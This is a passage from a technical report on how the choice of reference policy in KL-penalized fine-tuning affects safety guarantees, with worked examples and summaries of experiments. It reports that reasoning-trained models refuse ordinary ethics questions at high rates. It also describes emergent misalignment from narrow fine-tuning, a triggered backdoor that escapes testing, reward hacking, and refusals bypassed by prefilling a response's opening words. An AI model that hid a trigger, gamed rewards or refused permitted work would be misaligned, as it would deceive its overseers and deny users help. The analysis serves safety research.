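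A strong KL penalty toward GPT-3 does not restore GPT-3's abilities. One likely reason is that training computes the penalty only on responses to customers' prompts, so it affects answers to reading-comprehension questions only through generalization. Another is that the decline probably began before reinforcement learning. On SQuAD, without worked examples in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 52 and the SFT baseline of the same size scored 37. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning recovered much more of the lost performance than the penalty did.

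The comparison is weak evidence for treating the two references as interchangeable in a safety argument, because it measured benchmark scores and reward on a small model and did not measure harm.

### What supervised fine-tuning does to a distribution

Write D(y) for the share of example responses to a prompt that are y. The divergence from the examples to the model is

KL(D ‖ π) = Σ D(y) · ln D(y) − Σ D(y) · ln π(y).

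The first sum does not depend on the model. The second, with its minus sign, is the ordinary SFT loss. Minimizing that loss is therefore the same as minimizing this divergence, as Lambert shows. People call it the forward KL because the target distribution comes first. The pretrained model's probabilities do not appear in the divergence and affect the result only because training starts from the pretrained weights.

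The loss is large when the model gives low probability to something in the examples, whether or not it is good. Stiennon and colleagues criticize this objective for pushing the model to cover low-quality demonstrations too, and for not distinguishing an invented fact from a badly chosen synonym.

Suppose a pretrained model rarely answers a certain medical question, and 1 percent of the example answers are harmful mistakes. Fitting the examples perfectly changes the model as follows.

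| Kind of response | Pretrained model | Examples and fitted model | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the prompt without answering | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless answer | 0.199 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that samples from the pretrained model gives a harmful answer at most 1 percent of the time. If it samples from the fitted model instead, the limit is 10 percent. The ratio of 10 is specific to this example. If the pretrained model gave the harmful answer once in a million times, the fitted model would still give it once in a hundred, and the ratio would be 10,000. No setting of the SFT loss caps this ratio, so a cost bound for the pretrained model does not carry over to the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

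Instruction tuning can also produce a much better reference than the pretrained model. If the examples contained no harmful answers, the fitted model would give none. Whether the change helps or hurts, developers have to estimate the new checkpoint's downsides from scratch.

Fine-tuning on examples also tends to narrow what a model produces. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their models split probability between two versions of a sentence, such as one with "he" and one with "she". An even split scores 1 bit. The largest model's average fell from 0.74 bits to 0.50 after SFT on one such test, and from 0.41 to 0.24 on another. These are narrow tests of bias and don't measure variety in whole responses, but they show the model's probabilities becoming less even. A KL penalty toward that checkpoint preserves the narrower range, because it discourages the learner from making responses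 common again once SFT has made them rare.

The effects extend to inputs that the examples do not cover. Lambert recounts a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues on a navigation task. They trained models on instructions with absolute directions, such as north, and tested them on relative ones, such as left. Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on the relative directions from 80.8 to 91.8 percent. SFT lowered it from 80.8 to 1.3 percent, because the model had learned to map phrases straight to compass directions.

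SFT does not always make a model better at imitating people. The SFT baseline for InstructGPT was trained for 16 passes over its demonstrations. After the first pass, its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, which means it was getting worse at predicting what a contractor would write. The researchers continued because human ratings of its answers kept improving, and they chose the final checkpoint by its reward model score.

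The reference policy for InstructGPT was a different checkpoint from the model reported as "SFT". It was trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in, and the researchers selected it for low loss on held-out text of both kinds. It therefore imitates that text more faithfully than the "SFT" model does. The published safety results for "SFT" describe a related model, not the reference policy itself.

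### Experiments on the choice of reference

Ziegler and colleagues had already compared reinforcement learning from the pretrained model with reinforcement learning from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The starting point determined which strategy the model learned. When training started from the pretrained model, the resulting model copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time on news articles. When it started from the fine-tuned model, those rates were 6 and 30 percent, respectively.

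Labelers preferred the copying model in 80 percent of comparisons on Reddit posts and 74 percent on news. It was also more accurate, since copied sentences usually stay true. The researchers found 29 of its 30 news summaries accurate, against 20 of 30 for the other model. Fine-tuning on good human examples first was therefore no clear improvement by the labelers' standard. But the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a shortcut, so the result does not show that the pretrained start was better.

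*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) reported a result more favourable to instruction tuning. Its method samples 16 responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, and trains on it with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The researchers applied this method and standard RLHF to three versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA: the pretrained model, one fine-tuned on the preferred responses from about 49,500 preference pairs, and one fine-tuned on about 12,400 instruction demonstrations.

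From the pretrained model, RLHF did not raise the reward on held-out prompts, while SuperHF did. From the model trained on preferred responses, both methods made only marginal gains. From the instruction-tuned model, both beat drawing 16 responses and returning the best, and training worked across a wide range of penalty weights. Mukobi and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice, but it suggests only that the optimization problem was easier. The experiment can't separate the effects of the starting weights and the reference because they changed together. The RLHF runs were also fragile in general, with only 15 percent of them increasing the reward across the hyperparameter sweeps.

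In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested references other than the checkpoint where training starts. DPO allows this because it needs only the reference policy's probabilities for the recorded responses. They took two instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Llama 2, and trained each using either its own checkpoint or one of two stronger models as the reference. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 804 instructions with its own. The scores below are the best for each pairing over several values of β.

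| Learner | Before DPO | Own checkpoint as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Based on Llama 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference helped only when it came from the same family as the learner. With a stronger reference from a different family, the Llama-based learner scored lower than it had before training, and it broke down completely when β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that similar architecture or pretraining data makes two models compatible, but they have no measure of compatibility and tested only four pairings.

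The best β also depends on the reference. Each learner did best at 0.01 or 0.02 with its own checkpoint as the reference, and at 1.0 with a suitable stronger one. This fits the objective, since a small β lets a learner move away from a reference it has to improve on, while a large β keeps it close to a reference that is better than it is. The Mistral-based learner reached 20.25 with a reference that scores 20.55 on its own. So a reference policy can pull a learner toward new behaviour as well as hold it back. The learner might also pick up a stronger reference's hidden faults, though this experiment didn't test for that.

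Two other variants in effect use unusual references. One used the probability that the instruction-tuned model assigns to a response when it isn't given the prompt, and scored 13.63. The other rewarded high entropy, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference over all possible responses. It scored 12.84, and its outputs were about twice as long as those from ordinary DPO. Both scored below the 16.25 achieved with the learner's own checkpoint as the reference.

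In the sweep over β, both models scored best with a weak penalty, which is a problem for anyone who wants this reference to act as a tight limit. The best values were five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier recipes for both models. Halving β from its best value cut the Mistral-based model's score by about a quarter and brought the Llama-based model's score below its level before any DPO. Halving β once more made the Llama-based model's output degenerate. The setting that developers would choose for performance is thus close to the point where the penalty no longer keeps the model near the reference.

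Part of the reason to use a weak penalty is the checkpoint itself. The Mistral-based checkpoint gave the higher probability to the response GPT-4 scored as better in only 43.5 percent of pairs. DPO raised this to 49.5 percent at β = 0.1, no better than chance, and to 70.4 percent at β = 0.005. Length probably explains some of the low accuracy, since a longer response has a lower total probability and GPT-4 tends to favour longer ones. Still, a model that stays close to such a reference mostly keeps its ranking of responses.

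With a weak penalty (low β), a small group of tokens also became thousands of times less likely on average than under the reference, and the end-of-response token was among the most affected. Liu and colleagues conclude that a KL constraint on whole sequences does not effectively prevent extreme changes in the probabilities of single tokens.

Even so, the SFT model remains the default reference. *RbtAct* (2026), a recipe for training models to write peer-review comments that authors act on, still keeps it fixed as the reference in DPO. Lambert explains the custom by saying that the model one trains from has a style worth staying close to. That is a good reason to use the checkpoint as a reference, but it doesn't establish the claim about cost that the quantilizer argument depends on.

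### The case for trusting the checkpoint

People choose the examples for instruction tuning individually, which nobody does for pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues screened their contractors partly for the ability to spot harmful outputs, wrote detailed guidelines for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Later developers added examples of refusals, so that the checkpoint declines dangerous requests before reinforcement learning begins. Using this checkpoint as the reference helps the KL penalty preserve that behavior, which a pretrained model lacks.

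Developers can also test an instruction-tuned reference checkpoint on the kinds of instructions that customers send. A pretrained model is harder to test this way because many of its outputs don't answer the instruction.

InstructGPT's SFT baseline had mixed results in published tests. On the TruthfulQA benchmark, the largest SFT model gave true answers 52 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GPT-3. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 25 to 27 percent, so most of the gain came from true but uninformative answers. Human raters found the SFT baseline the least toxic of all the models but also rated it lowest on continuity with the prompt. The researchers suspect that it wrote very short or degenerate responses.

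During training, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request might be harmful, because the alternative raised design questions that they left for later. For the final evaluations, they asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead. The training examples were therefore carefully chosen, but for helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with avoiding harm.

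### When other models write the examples

Where a reference checkpoint's training data came from is the only ground for trusting it that covers harms nobody has listed. That ground was at least available in 2020 and 2022, because people had written the summaries and the instruction demonstrations.

Other models now write many of the examples. The comparison models in SuperHF included Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on demonstrations from GPT-3.5. The open recipe for Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, combines human-written examples with many responses from GPT-4o and programming answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experiments by Liu and colleagues also used preference data scored by GPT-4 instead of people.

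An instruction-tuned checkpoint trained on the answers of another company's model imitates a model that has already been trained with rewards. If that reward training taught the teacher to flatter users, its answers will contain flattery, and SFT will train the student to reproduce it along with everything else. When the student's developers then apply a KL penalty, they penalize departures from a distribution shaped by another company's reward function, usually without knowing what that function was.

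Model-written examples aren't necessarily worse than human-written ones. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, labelers gave the top overall score to 45 percent of the summaries from the model trained with feedback, and to 23 percent of those written by Reddit users. A well-tested teacher may also make fewer dangerous mistakes than a hurried contractor, and people are not reliable judges of quality either. The teacher could well be the better source for harms on a developer's list, but for harms that nobody has thought of, the developer can no longer rely on what people ordinarily do and has to trust the teacher's training instead.

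### Refusals that depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared aligned models with their pretrained versions. On harmful answers, the two differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens. A pretrained model also became much safer when the researchers began its response with the opening words of a refusal. So a checkpoint that refuses reliably may still have the pretrained model's tendency to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

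This means a learner can undo the refusals with little KL divergence from the checkpoint. Suppose a checkpoint begins to comply with a dangerous request only once in 10,000 times, but then continues as freely as its pretrained model. A learner that always complies adds ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, of divergence at the start of the response and none afterwards. If the checkpoint also had only a 10 percent chance of continuing to comply at each of 20 later sentences, the learner would add another 46 nats. Both checkpoints would pass the same test of how often they refuse, but the second would be a far stronger anchor. Anyone who can write the first words of the model's response, as some programming interfaces allow, also bypasses the first checkpoint's protection completely.

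Qi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to train on responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that the checkpoint learns to recover after a harmful start. This would improve the reference policy itself. The second is a fine-tuning loss that resists change more strongly at the first few tokens, which protects the refusal behavior there without extending it to later tokens.

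### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

Models generalize beyond their SFT examples, and developers rely on this. More than 96 percent of the InstructGPT data was in English, but the model could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, often answering in English. Models can also generalize from bad examples.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a chosen set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model apparently generalized from the implied intention behind the code. This intention is hard to filter for, because a reviewer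 checking each example for harmful statements would see only a programming answer.

One of their variants is especially hard to detect by testing. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model showed broad misalignment when the trigger was present and looked normal otherwise. Testers who do not know the trigger could draw any number of clean samples from such a checkpoint and approve it as a reference policy without learning how it behaves on prompts that contain the trigger.

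Many of the first misaligned models were also somewhat incoherent, which might have helped a developer notice that something was wrong. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later used other narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, to produce misaligned models whose answers were coherent 99 percent of the time. They found misalignment even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

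These experiments used deliberately bad datasets, whereas a curated instruction mix is mostly good. A few flawed examples among hundreds of thousands of sound ones are unlikely to have the same effect. Still, the experiments show that the harm from an instruction-tuned checkpoint is not a simple average of the harm visible in its training examples. That average, which the table of medical answers above suggests, holds only for prompts where the model has examples to fit.

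### The checkpoint against the four premises

The instruction-tuned checkpoint does best on the first premise, that the reference does little harm on the inputs the model will meet. Curation reduces harm on ordinary instructions, and tests can confirm this. But harm also depends on the input, as toxicity scores from the InstructGPT paper show. With no special instruction, the largest SFT baseline averaged 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When instructed to use maximally biased and offensive language, it scored 0.26, and the model after reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scored 0.43.

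That rise is small compared with what Taylor's bound allows, since a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can multiply the expected cost by up to ten. Ten times 0.26 is above the top of the scale, so the bound rules nothing out here. Even a true quantilizer offers no protection against a harm that is already common under the reference policy, so developers have to improve the checkpoint before they use it as an anchor.

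The checkpoint supports the second premise, about unlisted harms, less well than its careful curation suggests. Reviewers remove only the problems they recognize. For other problems, the checkpoint's behavior depends on the people or models that wrote the training answers and on how the model generalizes from them. Training on insecure code, for example, can make a model express hostility toward humans.

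The third premise requires a known ceiling on the density ratio to the trusted policy. Using this checkpoint as the reference at least means that the penalty is measured against the tested policy, if developers test the exact checkpoint, which they did not do in the InstructGPT evaluations. But there is still no known ceiling. InstructGPT used β = 0.02 with a learned reward model that has no fixed upper limit, and the DPO experiments favour β values in the same range.

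The fourth premise, that the bound stays small over every use, holds only if the rates are very low to begin with. In the medical example, the reference policy would give 10,000 harmful answers in a million uses before any optimization. A developer could reasonably accept the checkpoint as a reference when the concern is mild, frequent and measurable faults, such as rudeness or rambling. For rare and severe harms, they would need evidence from far more testing than anyone has published for these checkpoints, or from knowledge of how the examples were written.

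## How divergence adds up across training stages

If a developer runs several training stages and makes the latest checkpoint the reference policy each time, the KL penalty covers only the distance the learner has moved since the current stage began. This stage divergence appears in the training logs. Total divergence is the distance from the pretrained model after all the stages. A safety argument that relies on the pretrained model needs a limit on total divergence, and small stage divergences don't provide one.

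### Exponential tilts multiply

Call the first reference policy π_0, and give stage k a reward r_k and a penalty weight β_k. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the policy after stage k is the exponential tilt of the policy before it:

π_k(y) = π_(k−1)(y) · exp( r_k(y)/β_k ) / Z_k.

Substituting the same formula for π_(k−1), and continuing back to π_0, gives

π_n(y) = π_0(y) · exp( r_1(y)/β_1 + … + r_n(y)/β_n ) / (Z_1 · … · Z_n).

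The tilts multiply, so their exponents add. If all n stages use the same reward and β, the total exponent is n · r(y)/β, the same as for one stage with penalty weight β/n. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives this equivalence for reference resets. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves it for a method that fits the tilt by weighted supervised training and then uses the result as the next reference.

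The three responses from the start of the report have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. At β = 0.25, one stage raises the probability of the last response from 0.01 to 0.16. A second stage raises it to 0.64 and a third to 0.93. Although β stays the same, the pull toward π_0 is only a third as strong after three stages. Ten stages would each need β = 10 to move the model no further in total than one stage at β = 1.

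Training in stages can also make a weakly anchored policy easier to reach. Some methods draw their training data from the reference policy, so in a single stage a response with probability 0.001 would appear about once in 1,000 samples. After a few refreshes, the reference produces that response more often, which gives later stages more examples of it to reinforce. For reinforcement learning on the learner's own samples, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeated resets can reach the best policy through a series of small local improvements.

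### Repeated quantilization and repeated best-of-n

If every round uses the same utility function, n rounds of quantilization at fraction q equal a single round at q^n. For example, taking the best half twice leaves the best quarter. Ten rounds at q = 1/2 keep only the top 1/1,024 of the base distribution, and the ceiling on the density ratio rises from 2 to 1,024. If the base distribution does harm with probability 0.0001, the upper bound on the probability of harm is about 0.10 after ten rounds. After 14 rounds it is above 1 and no longer provides any guarantee.

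If the utility function changes between rounds, the slices no longer nest, but the ceiling on harm still doubles with each round, because a round can at most double any action's probability. Harm reaches that ceiling only if the harmful actions rank in the top half every time.

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, an essay about building question-answering systems by repeated quantilization, raises this problem with its own proposal. Systems sampled in one round supply both the trusted distribution and the utility function for the next, so a poor choice in one round spoils later rounds, and the quantilization step does not correct it. The essay suggests that if each round made the systems much better at detecting catastrophes, the risk added per round could shrink fast enough to keep the total negligible, but it gives no argument that the improvement would be large enough.

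The nearest equivalent for a language model is to test and repair it between stages. Halving the rate of harm after each round at q = 1/2 would cancel that round's worst-case increase. But confirming that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 samples without harm, and the developer would need new samples after every stage. Any harms the tests didn't cover would keep compounding.

Best-of-n sampling composes in the same way. Each draw from a best-of-n sampler is the best of n responses, so the best of n such draws is the best of n² original responses. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. Its method uses this rule to approach a large n by training toward a small one repeatedly. After ten rounds of best-of-2, equivalent to best-of-1,024, a harmful response with the highest reward and an original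 probability of 0.0001 has a probability of 0.097, slightly under the 0.10 that ten rounds of quantilization allow.

Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N is the exact optimum of KL-regularized training at β = 1/(N − 1), for a reward that depends on how a response ranks among the reference policy's outputs. So ten rounds of best-of-2 lower the effective β from 1 to 1/1,023, while ten tilts with a fixed reward lower it only from 1 to 1/10. Best-of-2 lowers β faster because each round recomputes the ranks against a stronger reference, which roughly doubles the reward gaps between responses.

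### Why stage divergences do not sum to the total

For any single response, the log-ratios do add up exactly:

ln[ π_n(y)/π_0(y) ] = ln[ π_1(y)/π_0(y) ] + … + ln[ π_n(y)/π_(n−1)(y) ].

The total divergence averages the left-hand side over samples from the final policy. Each stage's divergence averages that stage's term on the right-hand side over samples from the policy at the end of that stage. A response that was rare during the early stages therefore hardly affects their averages, even if the final policy produces it nearly every time.

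Suppose a bad response has probability 0.001 under π_0 and a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β = 1. The developer runs ten stages, each to its exact optimum, and resets the reference after each one. Every stage multiplies the odds of the bad response by e, so ten stages multiply them by e^10, or about 22,026. The final odds are 22,026 × 0.001/0.999, or about 22, which is a probability of about 0.96.

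| Stage | Probability of the bad response | Stage divergence (nats) | Sum of stage divergences so far | Divergence from π_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.029 | 0.48 | 6.4 |

No stage's divergence exceeds about 0.12 nats and all ten sum to about 0.48, yet the final policy is 6.4 nats from π_0. The first stage contributes 0.95 nats to that total, although its logged divergence was only 0.001. It raised the log-probability of the bad response by almost 1 nat, but only 0.27 percent of the samples at the end of that stage were bad, compared with 96 percent of the final policy's samples.

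If a developer keeps π_0 as the reference throughout, a logged divergence of 0.12 nats means that the bad response has a probability of at most about 4 percent. With resets, the probability could be 52 percent at the same logged divergence, and an alarm set at 0.2 nats would never go off.

Shorter steps widen the gap between the summed stage divergences and the total divergence from π_0. A hundred stages at β = 10 produce exactly the same final policy, still 6.4 nats from π_0, but their stage divergences sum to only 0.048 nats, and none is above 0.0013. A developer who resets more often therefore logs smaller divergences for the same final policy.

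When every stage uses the same reward, the total divergence from the starting model is at least the sum of the divergences from each stage, because each stage raises the average reward. With conflicting rewards, the total can be less than the sum. For example, if a second stage exactly undoes the first, the total is zero but the sum is positive.

Repeated quantilization is an exception because its density ratio is nearly constant. Each round at q = 1/2 adds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Over ten rounds with the same utility function, the per-round divergences sum to 6.9 nats, which is also the total divergence from the original model. Best-of-2 behaves more like the tilt. If ties are rare, each round has a divergence of 0.19 nats, so ten rounds sum to 1.9 nats. But ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the original model.

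The largest log-ratio over all responses does obey a sum bound. If each stage k multiplies any response's probability by at most M_k, then the n stages together multiply it by at most M_1 · … · M_n. In the ten-stage example, the largest log-ratios of the stages sum to 6.9 nats. The largest log-ratio of the final policy to π_0 is also 6.9 nats, because every stage favors the same response.

This matters for the premise that the final policy's density ratio to the trusted policy has a known upper bound. If developers had such a bound for each stage, they could multiply the bounds and see when the product became too large to be useful. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.43, the bound is about 10 for one stage and about 10,000 for four. They can't do this with a KL limit for each stage, because a KL limit doesn't bound the density ratio.

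They can still measure the total directly by sampling responses from the final model and scoring them under both that model and the first reference. If they saved the checkpoints in between, they can score the same responses under those too. The stages' log-ratios, averaged over the final model's samples, do sum to the total and show how much each stage contributed. This measurement also misses responses too rare to appear in the samples.

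### Different rewards, inexact training and supervised stages

Few pipelines optimize the same reward at every stage. When the rewards differ, the exponents still add, but a response gains only to the extent that the rewards consistently score it highly. Suppose ten reward models each score flattery 0.1 too high and β is 0.1. Each stage then multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over an equally good plain one by e, and all ten multiply them by about 22,000. If the errors were the same size but random in sign, the odds would typically rise or fall by a factor of about 24. Resets are therefore most dangerous when the rewards share a flaw, as they might if one judge model labeled the data for all of them.

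The order of the stages makes no difference in the formula, because it simply adds their contributions. A stage that penalizes harmful answers has the same effect whether it comes before or after a stage that rewards helpfulness. Real training stops short of each optimum and changes weights that all responses share, so there is no reason to expect this to hold there.

Ackermann and colleagues tested whether resets are equivalent to a smaller β, using summaries of Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model served as the ground truth, and the runs were trained against a second reward model fitted to its labels. One run kept the reference fixed at β = 0.06. Another used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, so after five stages it should have had the same optimum as the first. The two runs had roughly the same training reward at around 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly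 higher with resets.

No fixed β matched the run with resets. The researchers also kept the first reference and lowered β to β/2 for the second stage, β/3 for the third and so on, which has the same exact optimum as resetting at every stage. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. In their account, training settles late in each stage in a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward and the reward model is more accurate, and resets then keep the learner near that region.

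For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold model rated the trained model's summary higher than the reference summary in 78 percent of comparisons with resets and 62 percent without them. For the larger of two Qwen models, the figure was about 82 percent with or without resets. So the derivation predicted the training reward fairly well but summary quality poorly, and quality was better than predicted. A summarization score can't show whether resets also prevent rare, severe failures.

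The derivation doesn't apply to supervised stages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) models a supervised run as a series of checkpoints that each fit a target distribution at least as well as the one before, and a run on verifiable rewards as a series whose expected reward never falls. The SFT loss doesn't cap density ratios, so one supervised stage in the middle of a pipeline puts an unknown factor into the product of ceilings. However, clean examples in that stage may also remove a bad response that earlier tilts had made common.

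### What happens when instruction-tuned models learn to reason

Many developers turn an instruction-tuned model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined this extra stage by auditing 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Five were ordinary instruction-tuned models. The other ten represented three ways of adding reasoning: supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, distillation from a stronger reasoning model, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other.

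The researchers tested safety, toxicity, stereotyping, ethical judgment, privacy, and whether models declined to answer questions about events after their training data ended. They scored only the final answers. For the 1.5-billion-parameter models, they also sampled responses from each reasoning model and estimated its KL divergence from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They then estimated how far Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had diverged from its pretrained version.

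| Prompts | Pretrained to instruct | Instruct to GRPO | Instruct to SFT | Instruct to distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13 | 8 | 294 | 12 |
| Ethics, ordinary | 9 | 19 | 410 | 27 |
| Ethics, jailbreak | 10 | 23 | 430 | 32 |
| Toxicity, ordinary | 23 | 346 | 474 | 357 |
| Toxicity, adversarial | 19 | 345 | 474 | 352 |
| Toxicity, with instructions to avoid it | 17 | 325 | 465 | 330 |

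Kini and colleagues conclude that reasoning training causes much more drift than instruction tuning. That holds on the ethics and toxicity prompts, but on the news questions the GRPO and distilled models drifted less than the instruct model had. If the figures are in nats, even the smallest, 8.47, is enough for a model to always produce something that the instruct model produces once in about 4,800 responses.

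The large figures also need care because divergence over a whole response includes the written reasoning, where small differences per token accumulate. At 0.2 nats per token, a 2,000-token chain of reasoning adds 400 nats, whatever the final answer is. The researchers make this point with the chain rule, which splits the divergence into a part for the reasoning and a part for the answer given the reasoning. They don't report the two parts separately, so a figure of 474 could mean that the model gives harmful answers or just that it has started writing out its reasoning.

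Their tests of behaviour cover more models, and the figures below, in percent, are averages within each group.

| Measure | Instruct | GRPO | SFT | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, ordinary prompts | 17.7 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.9 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Correct ethical verdicts, ordinary prompts | 59.1 | 53.3 | 25.7 | 52.5 |
| Refusals of ordinary ethics questions | 0.5 | 15.8 | 82.7 | 32.0 |
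| Refusals of news questions past the cutoff | 24.5 | 16.7 | 77.4 | 8.2 |

The supervised models diverged most and often had the worst results, which supports the researchers' claim that greater drift accompanies a greater loss of trustworthiness. The GRPO and distilled models fit this pattern less well. On ordinary toxicity prompts, they had moved almost equally far, but average toxicity rose by 14 points in one group and by less than 3 in the other. On the news questions, the distilled model diverged little, but its group declined only a third as many unanswerable questions as the instruct group. Distillation even improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to give out personal data, the distilled models leaked it 5 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the instruct models and 83 percent for the supervised models.

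Comparing these averages is risky. The supervised group contains models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters from one series. The GRPO group has one 1.5-billion model and two 4-billion models, and the distilled group mixes Qwen and Llama models. All the groups share a single instruct average as their baseline. Some of the difference between groups must therefore come from model size and family. The divergences also cover only the smallest models.

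The paper's summary chart shows all six dimensions getting worse, but no single training method produced all six results. The drop in the safety score from 80 to 20 percent comes from distilled models, the stereotyping result comes from GRPO, and the rest come from supervised fine-tuning.

The labels also suggest, incorrectly, that two of the 1.5-billion-parameter models came from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DeepSeek made its distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a pretrained mathematics model, and the developers of DeepScaleR, the GRPO model, started from DeepSeek's distilled model. The two models are related to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but weren't trained from it, so their divergences from it don't measure what one stage of training added. The supervised column is the cleaner comparison.

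These figures also don't give the total divergence for a pipeline. Adding the 13 nats from pretrained to instruct and the 8 from instruct to GRPO would repeat the mistake of the ten-stage example, and the true divergence from the pretrained model could be above or below 21. Kini and colleagues describe their KL analysis as diagnostic, not causal. It is most useful as a warning that a model has changed on prompts where trust matters, but it doesn't show what has changed.

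### Other measurements along the pipeline

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares four public checkpoints from successive stages of OLMo-2-7B's training: the pretrained model and the models after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. On a task that required the model to recall information from its prompt, failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, likewise rose from 79 to 95 percent after SFT and then levelled off.

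The largest change thus came at the supervised stage, which had no reference policy or ceiling. This is only suggestive, because recall is a narrow skill and accuracy doesn't measure divergence. A model can also become much more likely to do something rare without any effect on either measure.

The same training stage can also remove more trained behaviour from one model than from another. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used GRPO to train two instruction-tuned models to find greatest common divisors. One had seen general web text at the end of pretraining, and the other had seen safety material. Both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 17 points in the web-text model and by 6 in the safety model, even though the reward had nothing to do with refusals. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models moved equally far in KL, but the result makes it doubtful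 that any given limit on divergence would protect every checkpoint equally well.

Comparing divergences between pipelines also requires a common unit. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) divides by the number of bytes of text, which removes the effect of response length and tokenization. In pretraining, consecutive checkpoints mostly differed by more than 10 bits per byte while the learning rate was warming up. Later in pretraining, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart differed less than models of different sizes. Divergence per byte is useful for comparing models, but a safety case also needs the divergence over whole responses.

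All four OLMo-2-7B checkpoints are public, so outside researchers can measure the total divergence from the pretrained model by sampling responses from the last checkpoint and scoring them under the other three. The same scores would show how much of that divergence arose at each stage.

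## Refreshing the reference in iterative preference optimization

The original DPO keeps one reference policy throughout training and learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Many later recipes change this. Some copy the current policy into the reference during training, while others run DPO in rounds, each with new data and usually a new reference. These changes are meant to improve benchmark scores and often do. But each new reference also ties the KL penalty to a model further from the checkpoint that somebody tested.

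### Why a fixed reference can stall DPO

The size of a DPO update depends on how far the learner has separated the two responses in a pair, relative to the reference. Let g be the learner-to-reference log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected response. The gradient for that pair is proportional to σ(−βg), which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as g grows. At β = 0.05, this factor is 0.12 when g is 40 nats and 0.01 when g is 92 nats.

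This shrinkage usefully slows training, but like the DPO loss itself, it depends only on the gap between the two responses. Suppose training has made the preferred response 20 nats less likely than under the reference and the rejected one 60 nats less likely. The 40-nat gap has reduced the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 and the updates to about a quarter of their original strength, even though the preferred response is now 485 million times less likely than under the reference.

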